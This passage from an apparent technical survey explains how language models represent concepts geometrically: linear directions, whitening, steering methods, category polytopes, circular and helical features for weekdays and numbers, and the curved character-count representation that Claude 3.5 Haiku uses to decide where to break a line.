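| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| The same text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Logistic regression is the usual way to fit a linear probe. The difference of means is the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones. Both methods classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but the difference of means changed the 13-billion-parameter model's answers far more.

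A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose every activation is

h = t (1, 0) + s (1, 1)

where t is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and s is an unrelated property that varies a great deal, such as length. The best probe is (1, −1), because its inner product with h is exactly t and s cancels out. The difference of means is (2, 0). Adding (2, 0) to a false statement changes t from −1 to 1 and does nothing else. Adding (1, −1) also raises t by 2, but it lowers s by 1 as well, since (1, −1) = 2 (1, 0) − (1, 1). The best direction for reading a concept is therefore not always the best one for changing it.

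The directions in the lower half of the table came from text that was neither true nor false and differed only in the probability the model assigned to the last word. One of them still scored 0.70. Truth and likelihood have a correlation of 0.95 in the Spanish statements, so the intervention may partly be changing likelihood. The reading experiments separate truth from likelihood better. "The city of Paris is not in France" is false, although the model gives "France" a higher probability there than any other country. On data where true statements tend to be unlikely, probes trained on likelihood did worse than chance. An intervention on negated statements would have been a better test. Marks and Tegmark also note that they cannot distinguish "true" from "commonly believed" with such uncontroversial facts.

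### Some concepts, some layers

Most later work has added examples of concepts represented as directions. Lee and colleagues list studies that found linear directions for concepts including sentiment, political perspective, refusal and sycophancy. They distinguish a strong hypothesis, that all features are linear directions, from a weak one, that some are. The strong version is false, since researchers have found concepts such as the days of the week laid out in circles. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because one example is enough to support it and no number of failures rules it out. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify the model, layer, concept and data for each claim.

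Whether a linear probe succeeds can depend on how the concept is defined. Researchers trained a small transformer on moves from the board game Othello and used linear probes to read the board from its activations. Probes that classified pieces as "black or white" were right 62 to 75 percent of the time. Probes that classified them as "mine or yours", where "mine" means the player about to move, reached 99 percent. The two descriptions are equivalent if one knows whose turn it is, but converting one to the other requires reversing the answer on every other move, which a linear probe cannot do.

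The theory covers less than the experiments. Park's results apply only to the activation just before the output, while Gurnee and Tegmark found that information about place and time levels off by around the middle of the network. Park's method also needs pairs of single words that differ in only one respect. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that truthfulness has no such pairs, so the theory does not apply to the direction Marks and Tegmark found.

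### Why the model does not fix the cosine

Comparing two concepts by the angle between their directions runs into the same problem as skip-gram's two tables, where an uneven stretch changed the cosines between words but not the objective. Take any invertible matrix A, multiply every final activation h by it, and multiply every token vector g by the transpose of its inverse. The scores stay the same:

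(A h) · (A⁻ᵀ g) = h · g

If A stretches the first coordinate tenfold, the activations (1, 1) and (−1, 1), which are at right angles, become (10, 1) and (−10, 1). Their cosine is now (−100 + 1)/101, or about −0.98. A token vector (3, 2) becomes (0.3, 2), and its scores with the two activations are still 5 and −1. The model makes the same predictions, but two unrelated activations now look like near opposites.

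LLaMA-2's last normalization step multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight, so one could carry out this stretch by multiplying the first of these weights by ten and dividing the first coordinate of every token vector by ten.

The freedom to change vectors without changing a model's output varies across the network. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, show that it also exists inside attention, which compares query and key vectors by their inner products. Stretching the queries along some directions and shrinking the keys to match preserves these inner products, so the cosine between two queries depends on an arbitrary choice. This change does not affect the residual stream. Stretching the residual stream itself unevenly would generally change the output, because the normalization steps depend on each vector's length. Rotations are still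 possible there, but they preserve cosines.

The three claims still hold after the stretch, since parallel offsets stay parallel and concepts that were readable with a linear probe remain readable. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory, describes a related theorem that, under certain conditions, a linear property holds either in all models with the same output probabilities or in none. But the stretch changes the vectors for reading and steering differently. If the vector (1, 1) served both purposes before the stretch, the steering vector becomes (10, 1) and the probe becomes (0.1, 1). Yao and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is a family of claims, and that evidence for one does not automatically support another.

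### Whitening

Park and colleagues looked for a measure of angle that such a stretch cannot affect. They started from the idea that causally separable concepts should be at right angles, and called any inner product with this property a causal inner product. Checking every pair of concepts is impractical, so they added an assumption about the vocabulary. If one picks a token at random, knowing whether it is French should reveal almost nothing about whether it is male or female. Under this assumption, one suitable choice is

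⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Σ⁻¹ b

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the token vectors, which records how much each coordinate varies over the vocabulary and how the coordinates vary together. Multiplying every token vector by Σ^(−1/2) and then using the ordinary inner product gives the same result. This step, called whitening, leaves the vocabulary equally spread out in every direction.

Suppose the vocabulary has only four words:

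| Word | Original vector | Stretched tenfold | Whitened |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | (0, −2) | (0, −2) | (0, −1.41) |
| queen | (−2, 0) | (−20, 0) | (−1.41, 0) |
| roi | (2, 0) | (20, 0) | (1.41, 0) |
| reine | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | (0, 1.41) |

In the original space, the gender offset is (−2, 2) and the language offset is (2, 2), with a cosine of 0. After the stretch, they are (−20, 2) and (20, 2), with a cosine of −0.98. The coordinates then have standard deviations of 14.1 and 1.41, and dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation brings the cosine back to 0. Whitening would give the same cosines for any other invertible A, because Σ changes with the vectors.

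The causal inner product also connects the different uses of a direction. If v is the offset direction for a concept, Σ⁻¹v is the vector to add to the activation, and Park and colleagues built their steering vectors this way. Marks and Tegmark have a similar formula for the middle of the network. Under suitable assumptions, the direction that logistic regression finds is the difference of means multiplied by the inverse covariance matrix of the activations.

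Most of the 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 were nearly at right angles to each other after whitening, but related ones, such as the various verb endings, were not. Other inner products also satisfy Park's conditions. The theory leaves d numbers free, one per dimension. Park and colleagues set them all to 1 and write that they have no principle for choosing them. Ordinary cosines also work better than we would expect from the argument about A. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* attributes this to a tendency of gradient descent.

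### A geometry based on the output

Whitening uses one covariance matrix for the entire space. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) argue that no single flat geometry is enough, and that two activations should count as close if they lead to similar next-token probabilities.

A straight line between two activations can pass through a region where the model's top prediction is a token that neither activation favored. For example, one activation might give "Paris" a probability of 79 percent, "Berlin" 1 percent and "the" 20 percent, while the other swaps the probabilities of the two cities. At the midpoint, each token's probability is proportional to the square root of the product of its two original probabilities, so "Paris" and "Berlin" get 24 percent each and "the" rises to 53 percent.

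The alternative is to describe each activation by the average of all token vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model gives them. Halfway between two such averages, the probabilities themselves are averaged, so the cities get 40 percent each and "the" stays at 20. Ordinary steering adds a multiple of the probe to the activation. Dual steering, the method that Park, Nief and colleagues propose, adds it to the weighted average instead. To find the matching change Δh in the activation, it takes small steps that satisfy

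Σ(h) Δh = ε β

where β is the probe, ε is a small number and Σ(h) is the covariance of the token vectors, weighted by their current probabilities. If all tokens were equally likely, Σ(h) would be the matrix used for whitening, and the first step would point along Σ⁻¹β, as in the 2023 method. In practice the probabilities are very uneven and change as one steers, so the path bends.

The researchers prove that, among all activations with the desired probe reading, dual steering reaches the one whose output probabilities differ least from the original ones, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. In Gemma-3-4B, they steered verbs toward the third person after a phrase ending "what it costs US taxpayers to build and". Ordinary steering gave much of the probability to unrelated words such as "to", while dual steering shifted probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates".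 Dual steering also kept unrelated predictions more stable over a range of concepts, both in Gemma and in a model that matches images with text.

Park, Nief and colleagues also criticize how the 2023 paper tested steering. It checked that adding the gender vector raised the score of "queen" relative to "king" without changing the score of "King" relative to "king". A vector could pass this test and still raise the score of "to" so much that the model would be unlikely to produce any of these words. The new method, however, needs a good probe, and its theory and experiments concern only the last layer, whereas researchers often steer in the middle of the network. It also needs a correction when nearly all the probability is on a few tokens. For example, if only "father" and "uncle" have any probability, the weighted covariance contains no information about the direction toward "mother".

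### Categories as polytopes

Word pairs work for concepts with two opposite values, but "animal" has no opposite. Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, which first appeared in 2024, extended the theory to such concepts by giving each one a vector with a definite length as well as a direction. This led to two claims about shape:

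- A set of alternatives forms a polytope, a shape with flat sides. The vectors for mammal, bird, fish and reptile would be the corners of a tetrahedron.
- Levels of a hierarchy are at right angles. The difference between the vectors for mammal and animal is perpendicular to the vector for animal, so changing a mammal into a bird should not make it any less of an animal.

They found both patterns in Gemma and LLaMA-3, using word lists from WordNet, a database that sorts English nouns into categories and subcategories.

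Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues replied in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that the same patterns appear almost everywhere, including for arbitrary sets of words. Polytopes, for example, appear because any four points form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane, which hardly ever happens in a space with thousands of dimensions.

For hierarchies, a simplified calculation makes the same point. Take N word vectors of length 1, all at right angles to one another, as random vectors in many dimensions nearly are. Let a be the average of all N, and let m be the average of any n of them. Then m · a = 1/N and a · a = 1/N, so

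(m − a) · a = 0

The difference between the smaller group's vector and the larger group's vector is exactly perpendicular to the larger group's vector, whatever the words mean. The published estimates are more elaborate than plain averages, but they also come from word lists in which every word listed as a mammal is also listed as an animal.

In response, Choe and colleagues replaced the vector for animal with a random one, and the right angle disappeared. Lee and colleagues replied that this also follows from the number of dimensions. A random vector r is nearly perpendicular to m, so (m − r) · r is close to −|r|². If m and r have the same length, the cosine is about −0.71, again regardless of meaning. The comparison does show that the vectors for mammal and animal are related, but two averages taken over many of the same words would be related anyway.

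The objection also weakens part of the 2023 evidence. In a space with as many dimensions as LLaMA-2's, random directions are nearly perpendicular, so we should expect right angles between unrelated concepts, and whitening can produce them even for random vectors. The angles that are not right angles, the comparison with random word pairs, and the steering results are more informative. The space may still reflect hierarchies. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) finds that the geometry of hierarchies is robust, but concludes that it does not require exactly perpendicular concept directions.

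### Angles that match human ratings

Concepts that people associate with each other offer a better test of whether angles carry meaning, because their directions should not be perpendicular. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) used a new survey in the tradition of Osgood's rating scales. In the survey, 1,750 Americans rated words on scales such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise, with an average of 24 ratings per word and scale. The researchers dropped unsuitable scales and words that the models split into several tokens, leaving 301 words and 28 scales.

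Each scale was based on ten pairs of antonyms, such as good–bad and great–awful. The difference between the two words' vectors in a language model's embedding table gave an offset for each pair. The scale's direction was the average of the ten offsets after each was scaled to length 1, and a word's position on the scale was the cosine between its vector and this direction. In three sizes of Gemma 3, the positions correlated with the human ratings at 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale. Results for Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 were similar but somewhat weaker.

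The scales were also related to one another much as they were in the survey. People who call a thing soft also tend to call it kind, and the directions for soft and kind point partly the same way. In the 12-billion-parameter model, many pairs of directions had cosines between 0.1 and 0.3, far more than chance would produce at this model's width. Across all pairs of scales, these cosines correlated at 0.76 with the correlations between the human ratings.

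Kozlowski and colleagues then applied principal component analysis to the words' positions on the 28 scales. The first three components accounted for 40 to 55 percent of the variance, compared with about 11 percent for any three components if the scales had been unrelated. The first component was clearly good–bad, and the third was roughly activity. The second was closer to vividness than to the survey's strong–weak factor, with "spicy" and "fiery" at one end and "plain" at the other. The models therefore reproduce Osgood's three factors only in part.

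These angles affect steering. Moving a word's vector by c along one direction changes its inner product with another direction by c times their cosine. To test whether the model's answers would also change, the researchers moved each word's vector along one scale by 35 percent of its length, restored the original length, and prompted the model to choose whether it associated the word more with, say, "kind" or "cruel". Moving "winter" toward "beautiful" also shifted the model's answers toward "kind". Over all pairs of scales, the size of this side effect rose in proportion to the cosine. In the smallest model, it averaged about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs.

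Whitening would reduce such side effects, but it lowered the average correlation with human ratings by about 20 percent. Kozlowski and colleagues conclude that the overlap between directions is part of the meaning, not noise. Whether to whiten therefore depends on the purpose. Park's inner product is meant to separate concepts that can vary freely, so this result does not refute it. Someone who wants to change a word's gender without changing its language has reason to whiten the space, but the original cosines are better for finding out what people associate with "winter."

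An embedding table contains no context, so Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, repeated the study in the middle layers of Llama 3 models with 3 billion and 70 billion parameters. They used all 360 words in the survey and 32 scales, and averaged the activations from four prompts, such as "Tell me about" followed by the word, to get each word's vector. Correlations with human ratings ranged from 0.3 to more than 0.8. The first three components accounted for more than 70 percent of the variance in the words' positions. They also accounted for more than 45 percent of the variance in the scale directions themselves, which do not depend on the choice of words, in the small model and 33 percent in the large one. If the scale directions were perpendicular, the figure would be about 9 percent.

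Steering along one concept's direction again had side effects on other concepts, in line with the cosines between their directions. Kozlowski and Boutyline found that both the side effects and the intended effects were smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model, the side effects much smaller. The larger model may therefore be harder to steer, rather than better at keeping concepts apart.

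## Circles, helices and other curved structures, 2024 to 2026

One direction is sometimes too few to represent a set of related concepts, such as the days of the week. If Monday to Sunday lay in order along a line, Sunday and Monday would be at opposite ends, although they are consecutive days. Counting forward could also lead to a position with no day. With Monday at 0 and Thursday at 3, five days after Thursday would be at 8, but the line ends with Sunday at 6. Placing the days on a circle solves both problems but requires two dimensions.

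### Features that cannot be split

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched language models for structures like this. They first needed a definition, because any two unrelated directions also span a plane. They call a feature with several coordinates reducible if one can rotate and shift those coordinates into two parts, a and b, that meet either of these conditions:

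- a and b are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a) p(b)
- the inputs fall into two groups that don't overlap, and b is always 0 in one of them

The paper's example of the first is the latitude and longitude of places, and its example of the second is a one-hot code for dog breeds. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift splits it. In a circle of weekdays with Monday at (1, 0), for example, a first coordinate of −0.90 means the day is Thursday or Friday, so the second coordinate must be 0.43 or −0.43. The two coordinates are not independent, and rotating the circle does not make them independent.

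Real data rarely meets such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close a feature comes to each. For the first, they find the rotation in which a gives the least information about b and measure how much it still gives. For the second, they find the largest share of points that fits into a narrow band around a straight line. If the points form seven tight clusters evenly spaced on a circle, this share is about two sevenths, because a line can pass through at most two clusters.

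To find candidates, Engels and colleagues grouped the directions of a sparse autoencoder by cosine similarity and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2, those for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combined score for irreducibility. When plotted, the weekdays, months and years each lie in order around a circle. Mistral 7B has similar circles for weekdays and months. They found few other shapes they could interpret, and they don't know whether that is because few exist or because their method misses them.

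These results are consistent with the broader idea that activations are sums of separate parts, because a circle lies in a flat plane and a linear probe can read both coordinates of a point on it.

### Thursday plus five days

On the circle, day number n is at the point

(cos(2πn/7), sin(2πn/7))

and moving forward by m days is a rotation by m × 2π/7. Thursday is number 3, so its point is (−0.90, 0.43), at an angle of 154 degrees. Adding five days is a rotation by 5 × 2π/7, or 257 degrees. The new angle is 411 degrees, which is the same as 51 degrees, and the point there is (0.62, 0.78). This is day number 1, Tuesday. The step past Sunday needs no special rule, because a full turn returns to the same place.

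Engels and colleagues gave models 49 questions of the form "Two days from Monday is" and 144 similar questions about months. Llama 3 8B answered 29 of the day questions and 143 of the month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 got only 8 and 10 right, about as many as random guessing would, even though it has the circles too.

They then intervened on the activation at the starting day. They fitted a probe on its first five principal components that maps each day to its ideal point on the circle. They replaced a prompt's point with another day's and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts, to remove any other information about the original day. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. They also tried points inside and outside the circle, and in Mistral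 7B the answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

This is good evidence that the models read the starting day from the circle, but it doesn't show that they reach the answer by rotation. Any method of adding days depends on the starting day, so changing that day would change the answer whichever method the models use.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a related shape for numbers in three models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They describe the activation for a number a with nine quantities. One is a itself, and the other eight are

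cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

With a single period T, this would be a helix, like a spiral staircase, where the angle repeats as the height rises. Here, four circles with different periods share one height. The circle with T = 10 represents the number's last digit, and the one with T = 2 represents whether the number is odd or even.

Addition can then work by rotation, as on a clock. To add 37 and 25 on the circle with period 10, 7 tenths of a turn plus 5 tenths makes 12 tenths, which is the same position as 2 tenths, so the last digit is 2. On the circle with period 2, both numbers are odd, so each is a half turn. Together they make a full turn, so the sum is even. On the circle with period 100, 37 hundredths of a turn plus 25 hundredths makes 62 hundredths. All three results match the sum, 62, and no digit has to be carried from one circle to another.

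To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark took a prompt with a different first number and replaced its activation with one rebuilt from the nine quantities for a. They measured how much this raised the score of the correct answer for a, and compared the increase with what they got from using the full activation for a or only its first nine principal components.

| Task | Full activation | Nine principal components | Helix |
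|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 |

The helix does better than the principal components on addition and subtraction but worse on the last three tasks, which probably rely on further structure in how numbers are represented. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the result can't be explained by nine adjustable quantities being enough to fit anything.

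When GPT-J adds a and b, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy the helices for both numbers to the last token. Feed-forward blocks in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and those in layers 19 to 27 use it to produce the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the middle blocks rely on identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but they could not isolate this step.

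Number circles also matter for calendar questions. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions like "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers, rather than rotating the circle of months, and converts the result, 14, into February in later layers.

The main evidence comes from moving activations between prompts. Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which optimizes a small set of directions so that replacing the activation's values along them changes the output as predicted. When they transferred this part of the activation from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they transferred it from a question about six months after August into an addition prompt, the model answered 14, or sometimes 114. Including answers like 114,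 the predicted sum appeared in more than 60 percent of cases, and the model never answered with a month. Sums of 9 and 21 both lead to September but produced different numbers, so the model had not yet reduced them to a position in the year.

The addition happens in layer 18 at the last token. Probes find no circle of months or weekdays for the answer there, and one appears reliably only in layers 22 to 25. The circles in layer 18 have periods of 2, 5, 10 and other numbers suited to decimal counting, and 28 neurons perform most of the computation. Switching them off lowered accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 percent, while keeping only these neurons in the layer's feed-forward block left accuracy at 86 percent. Switching off just the two neurons for odd and even shifted probability to neighboring answers, which suggests why the model uses short periods even though a long one could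 in principle distinguish all the sums.

Feucht and colleagues studied one model and only questions that count forward. Still, their result is a clear example of a circle that represents the input and output of a calculation but not the calculation itself.

### How a model decides when to break a line

Text in old emails, source code and court rulings often has a fixed line width. To predict where such a line ends, a language model has to track how many characters the line already contains, although it receives only tokens of varying length. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published in October 2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

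In the main example, the line width is 50 characters and the current line has reached 42, which leaves 8. The next word is "aluminum", which needs ten characters with its space and period, so the model should start a new line. A shorter word such as "tin", which needs five, would fit on the current line. The model has to work out the width from the earlier lines because the prompt doesn't include it.

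The model first counts the characters in the line. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages form a curve through several dimensions rather than a straight line, even though a linear probe after layer 1 predicts the count with an R² of 0.985. Six principal components account for 95 percent of the curve's variation. Removing this six-dimensional subspace substantially harmed the model's predictions only when the next token was a line break. When the count was 42, replacing the part of the activations in this subspace with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line.

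The second step compares the count with the line width, which the model represents on a similar curve at the tokens for line breaks. An attention head does this with a query from the current position and a key from the previous line break. A simplified version with two dimensions shows why a curve helps. Place a count i at an angle of 2i degrees and a width k at 2k degrees, and let the head rotate every count by 16 degrees. The inner product of two vectors of length 1 is then

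cos(2(i + 8 − k) degrees)

This reaches its maximum of 1 when exactly 8 characters remain, whether the numbers are 42 and 50 or 72 and 80. If each quantity were represented by a single direction, the inner product would be proportional to i × k, which is 2,100 in the first case and 5,760 in the second. It would grow with both numbers, so it could not show that they are close.

Two dimensions, however, don't separate nearby counts well. With 18 characters remaining instead of 8, the cosine is still 0.94. The extra twists in the real curve separate neighboring counts more sharply without making any of the vectors very long. The vectors for count and width have a cosine of at most about 0.25 in the residual stream, but inside the attention head they line up almost perfectly when the count is slightly below the width.

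A single head still leaves some distances ambiguous. For example, one head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. The model therefore uses several heads with different offsets, and the sum of their outputs forms a curve on which all the distances are distinct. Gurnee and colleagues compare this to stereoscopic vision.

In the last step, the model determines whether the next word fits. Late in the network, the number of characters left on the line and the length of the likely next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so they can be treated as two coordinates. With 8 characters left, the coordinates are (8, 10) for "aluminum" and (8, 5) for "tin". The model should break the line if the second number is larger, and a straight boundary separates those cases from the rest. On real text, the boundary that Gurnee and colleagues derived from averages scored a randomly chosen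 line end higher than another position 91 percent of the time. Some of the error comes from the model's wrong guesses about the next word.

### Distance along a curve

A curve changes what a cosine between two activations means. For two vectors of length 1, the squared straight-line distance is 2 − 2 cos(v, w), so the cosine measures a shortcut through the inside of the curve. The weekday circle shows the difference:

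| Days apart | Cosine | Straight-line distance | Distance along the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 2 | −0.22 | 1.56 | 1.80 |
| 3 | −0.90 | 1.95 | 2.69 |

If the days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle, moving three days away instead of two adds as much distance along the circle as moving the first day does, but less than half as much in a straight line. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025), Alexander Modell, Patrick Rubin-Delanchy and Nick Whiteley explain how cosines can still preserve distances within the concept. Suppose that for values a small distance δ apart, the cosine is about 1 − k²δ²/2, with the same k everywhere. The straight-line distance between their vectors, scaled to length 1, is then about kδ. Adding up these small steps along a path gives k times the path's length in the concept, so the length of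 the shortest route along the manifold (a smooth curve or surface) is proportional to distance in the concept itself.

Only cosines between close neighbors have to follow this rule. Cosines between distant values can be misleading. In the line-break study, the cosine between the vectors for two counts falls as the counts move apart, becomes negative and then rises above zero again. Gurnee and colleagues reproduced this ripple by compressing 150 vectors, each similar only to its neighbors, into five dimensions. A positive cosine between two distant counts is a side effect of the compression and does not mean that the counts are related.

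An embedding space can contain smooth curves for particular concepts without being smooth overall. In *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025), Michael Robinson and colleagues tested the embedding tables of several open language models. On a smooth surface of dimension n, doubling a small radius around a point should multiply the number of neighbors by about 2ⁿ. They found that the surroundings of many tokens are too irregular for any smooth surface, even under a looser definition than the usual one. This result is compatible with the curves described above, because it concerns the fixed embeddings of a whole vocabulary, while the curves come from averaging activations for one carefully chosen concept. But it means that one cannot assume a smooth path exists between two arbitrary tokens.

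### How sparse autoencoders cut curves into pieces

Engels and colleagues explain why sparse autoencoders, which are penalized for each direction they use, are poorly suited to circles. Two directions are enough to describe the plane, but most points would then need both. The penalty is lower if the autoencoder learns many directions around the circle, so that each point is close to one of them. The autoencoder can therefore reconstruct the activation accurately and still represent one two-dimensional feature as a collection of apparently separate ones.

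The same happened with the character count. Gurnee and colleagues used a variant of the sparse autoencoder with 10 million learned directions, and ten of these covered the curve. One was active between about 35 and 55 characters, another between 45 and 65, and the ranges widened at higher counts. At most counts two were active, and their relative strengths showed where the activation lay between them. Together, the ten directions closely reproduced the curve for all 150 counts, with slight kinks near each direction.

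So the separate features lose little information about the count, but a list of them does not show that they belong together or in what order. Explaining a line break then requires tracing many separate interactions instead of the rotation of one curve. Gurnee and colleagues call this a "complexity tax". They accept it because they found the curve by first noticing the family of features. Grouping directions by cosine similarity, as Engels and colleagues did, can identify features that belong together, but someone still has to recognize the shape. The grouping seems to capture something stable. Engels and colleagues fitted one probe within the plane that the grouping found in layer 8 of Mistral 7B, and another in the ordinary way. The ordinary probe worked slightly better in layer 8, but it had almost no effect when they used it two layers earlier, where the probe fitted within the plane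 still worked well.

### Steering along the curve

Ordinary steering moves an activation in a straight line. On the weekday circle, the midpoint of the line from Monday to Thursday is close to the center, at only 22 percent of the radius, and far from the points for Tuesday and Wednesday. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested whether following the curve works better.

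The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They averaged the layer 28 activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted another curve to the model's output probabilities, which also reflect the order of the answers. When the answer is Friday, for example, most of the remaining probability is on Thursday and Saturday. They then moved activations from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the activation curve or in a straight line, and added up how far the outputs strayed from the probability curve.

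| Concept | Deviation, along the curve | Deviation, straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On average, outputs strayed 2.8 times as far with straight-line steering as with steering along the curve. Steering along the curve moved probability from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday in turn. Steering in a straight line made it jump between days that are not neighbors and, near the middle, sometimes shift to unrelated words. Distances between outputs also matched distances along the activation curve much better than straight-line distances (for ages, the correlations were 0.999 and 0.36).

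Wurgaft and colleagues also chose a path along the curve of outputs and optimized for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, these activations followed the activation curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, both values were lower, at 0.47 and 0.24.

These conditions favor the method because the concepts have a known order, the answers are values of the concept itself, and layer 28 is near the end of a 32-layer model, where activations translate fairly directly into output scores. Wurgaft and colleagues leave to future work concepts such as refusal or sycophancy, which have no obvious curve to fit.

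The choice of layer mattered a great deal. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved activations in layer 2 of the same model around the weekday circle. The outputs hardly changed near each day but changed rapidly between days. Tiny changes to the activation had the least effect at the seven days, and these insensitive regions extended outward from the circle like spokes.

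Gupta and colleagues also looked for inputs whose activations would naturally fall between two days. They tried time of day because Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" moves the activation toward Sunday and "very late" moves it toward Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues confirmed the shift, but clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, like "very rainy", had effects of similar size. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted for an event by less than 0.02 hours, while a change of the same size in a direction outside the circle's plane shifted it by one to two hours.

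For sentences that left the day uncertain, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", activations moved inward along one day's spoke as the odds of the two days became more even. They did not move around the circle into the gaps between days. In ordinary web text, the points for each day were widely scattered. Most of the scatter came from the preceding words, which shifted all seven days together. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted that common shift, seven separate clusters remained.

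Part of the switch-like pattern comes from the scores of the weekday tokens themselves, and weekdays are discrete, so a curve for color or age may well behave differently. For weekdays, the model determines the order of the seven points on the circle, but researchers seem to have added the arcs between them by drawing a line through the points.

### Comparing numbers along straight lines

Numbers are a harder test because their curve is well documented and their intermediate values are meaningful. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct completes prompts like "The maximum of 60 and 10 is". The activations for numbers lie on a curve in this model too, but the model largely relies on single directions to compare them.

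Call the two numbers y₁ and y₂. At the token where y₁ ends, a direction u in layer 13 carries its size. The position along u rises with the number, though not in equal steps. One attention head in layer 14 looks back from y₂ to y₁, whatever the numbers are, and copies the size of y₁ into a new direction v₁. The size of y₂ is already there, along another direction v₂. The residual stream adds the two:

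x = v₁ f₁(y₁) + v₂ f₂(y₂)

Here f₁ and f₂ are the scales on which the model represents the two sizes. The cosine between v₁ and v₂ is −0.08, so the two numbers hardly interfere with each other, and each pair has its own point in a plane. A straight line in this plane separates the pairs where y₁ is larger from those where y₂ is larger.

The network applies this boundary over two layers. Six neurons in layer 14 respond to limited regions of the plane. Some compare the two numbers within a certain range, and others only detect that the numbers are in a range. Six neurons in layer 15 combine these partial results into an answer that holds for all two-digit numbers, and write it along one direction that indicates whether the first or the second number is larger. Hindupur and colleagues picked these 12 neurons from 37,888 because they ranked among the 20 most influential both when the first number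 changed and when the second did.

In each intervention, the researchers run one prompt but set its coordinate along u to the value from another prompt. For example, when a prompt containing 12 and 61 is given the coordinate from one containing 99 and 61, the model answers 12. It treats the first number as the larger one but reads that number's value from the current prompt, so these layers pass on the larger number's position in the prompt, not the number itself. The table shows how often such replacements produced the predicted answer.

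| What was replaced | First number changed | Second number changed |
|---|---|---|
| u, at the first number | 94% | not tested |
| v₁, in the copying head's output | 46% | 0% |
| v₂ | 0% | 78.5% |
| The plane of v₁ and v₂ | 81% | 94% |
| The answer direction in layer 15 | 100% | 65% |

Holding the 12 neurons at their old values made replacements in the plane much less effective. Holding 12 random neurons served as a control. With three numbers, the model appears to extend the same method. At each new number, it records whether that number is the largest so far, and an attention head in layer 20 combines these records before the answer.

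The evidence for u calls for some caution, because replacing the entire activation at the first number, including the part along u, produced an answer with the right first digit in only 7 percent of cases. Other parts of the activation may counteract the change, or the optimized direction may use a route that the model does not normally depend on. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that distributed alignment search can find such shortcuts. The evidence for v₂ does not have this weakness, because v₂ is the first principal component of the activations. The experiments show only that these directions are enough to change the answer, so the model might still compare numbers by another route if they were removed.

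It makes sense that comparing numbers would not use most of the curve that represents each one. On a circle with period 10, 17 and 97 are at the same point, which helps with finding the last digit of a sum but not with deciding which number is larger. Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix also has a straight component, the number itself, and comparison needs only a component like this. The line-break study conflicts with this less than the two titles suggest. Claude 3.5 Haiku needs a curve to detect that a count is close to a particular width, but when it finally decides whether a word is longer than the remaining space, it also uses two nearly perpendicular sets of directions and a flat boundary.

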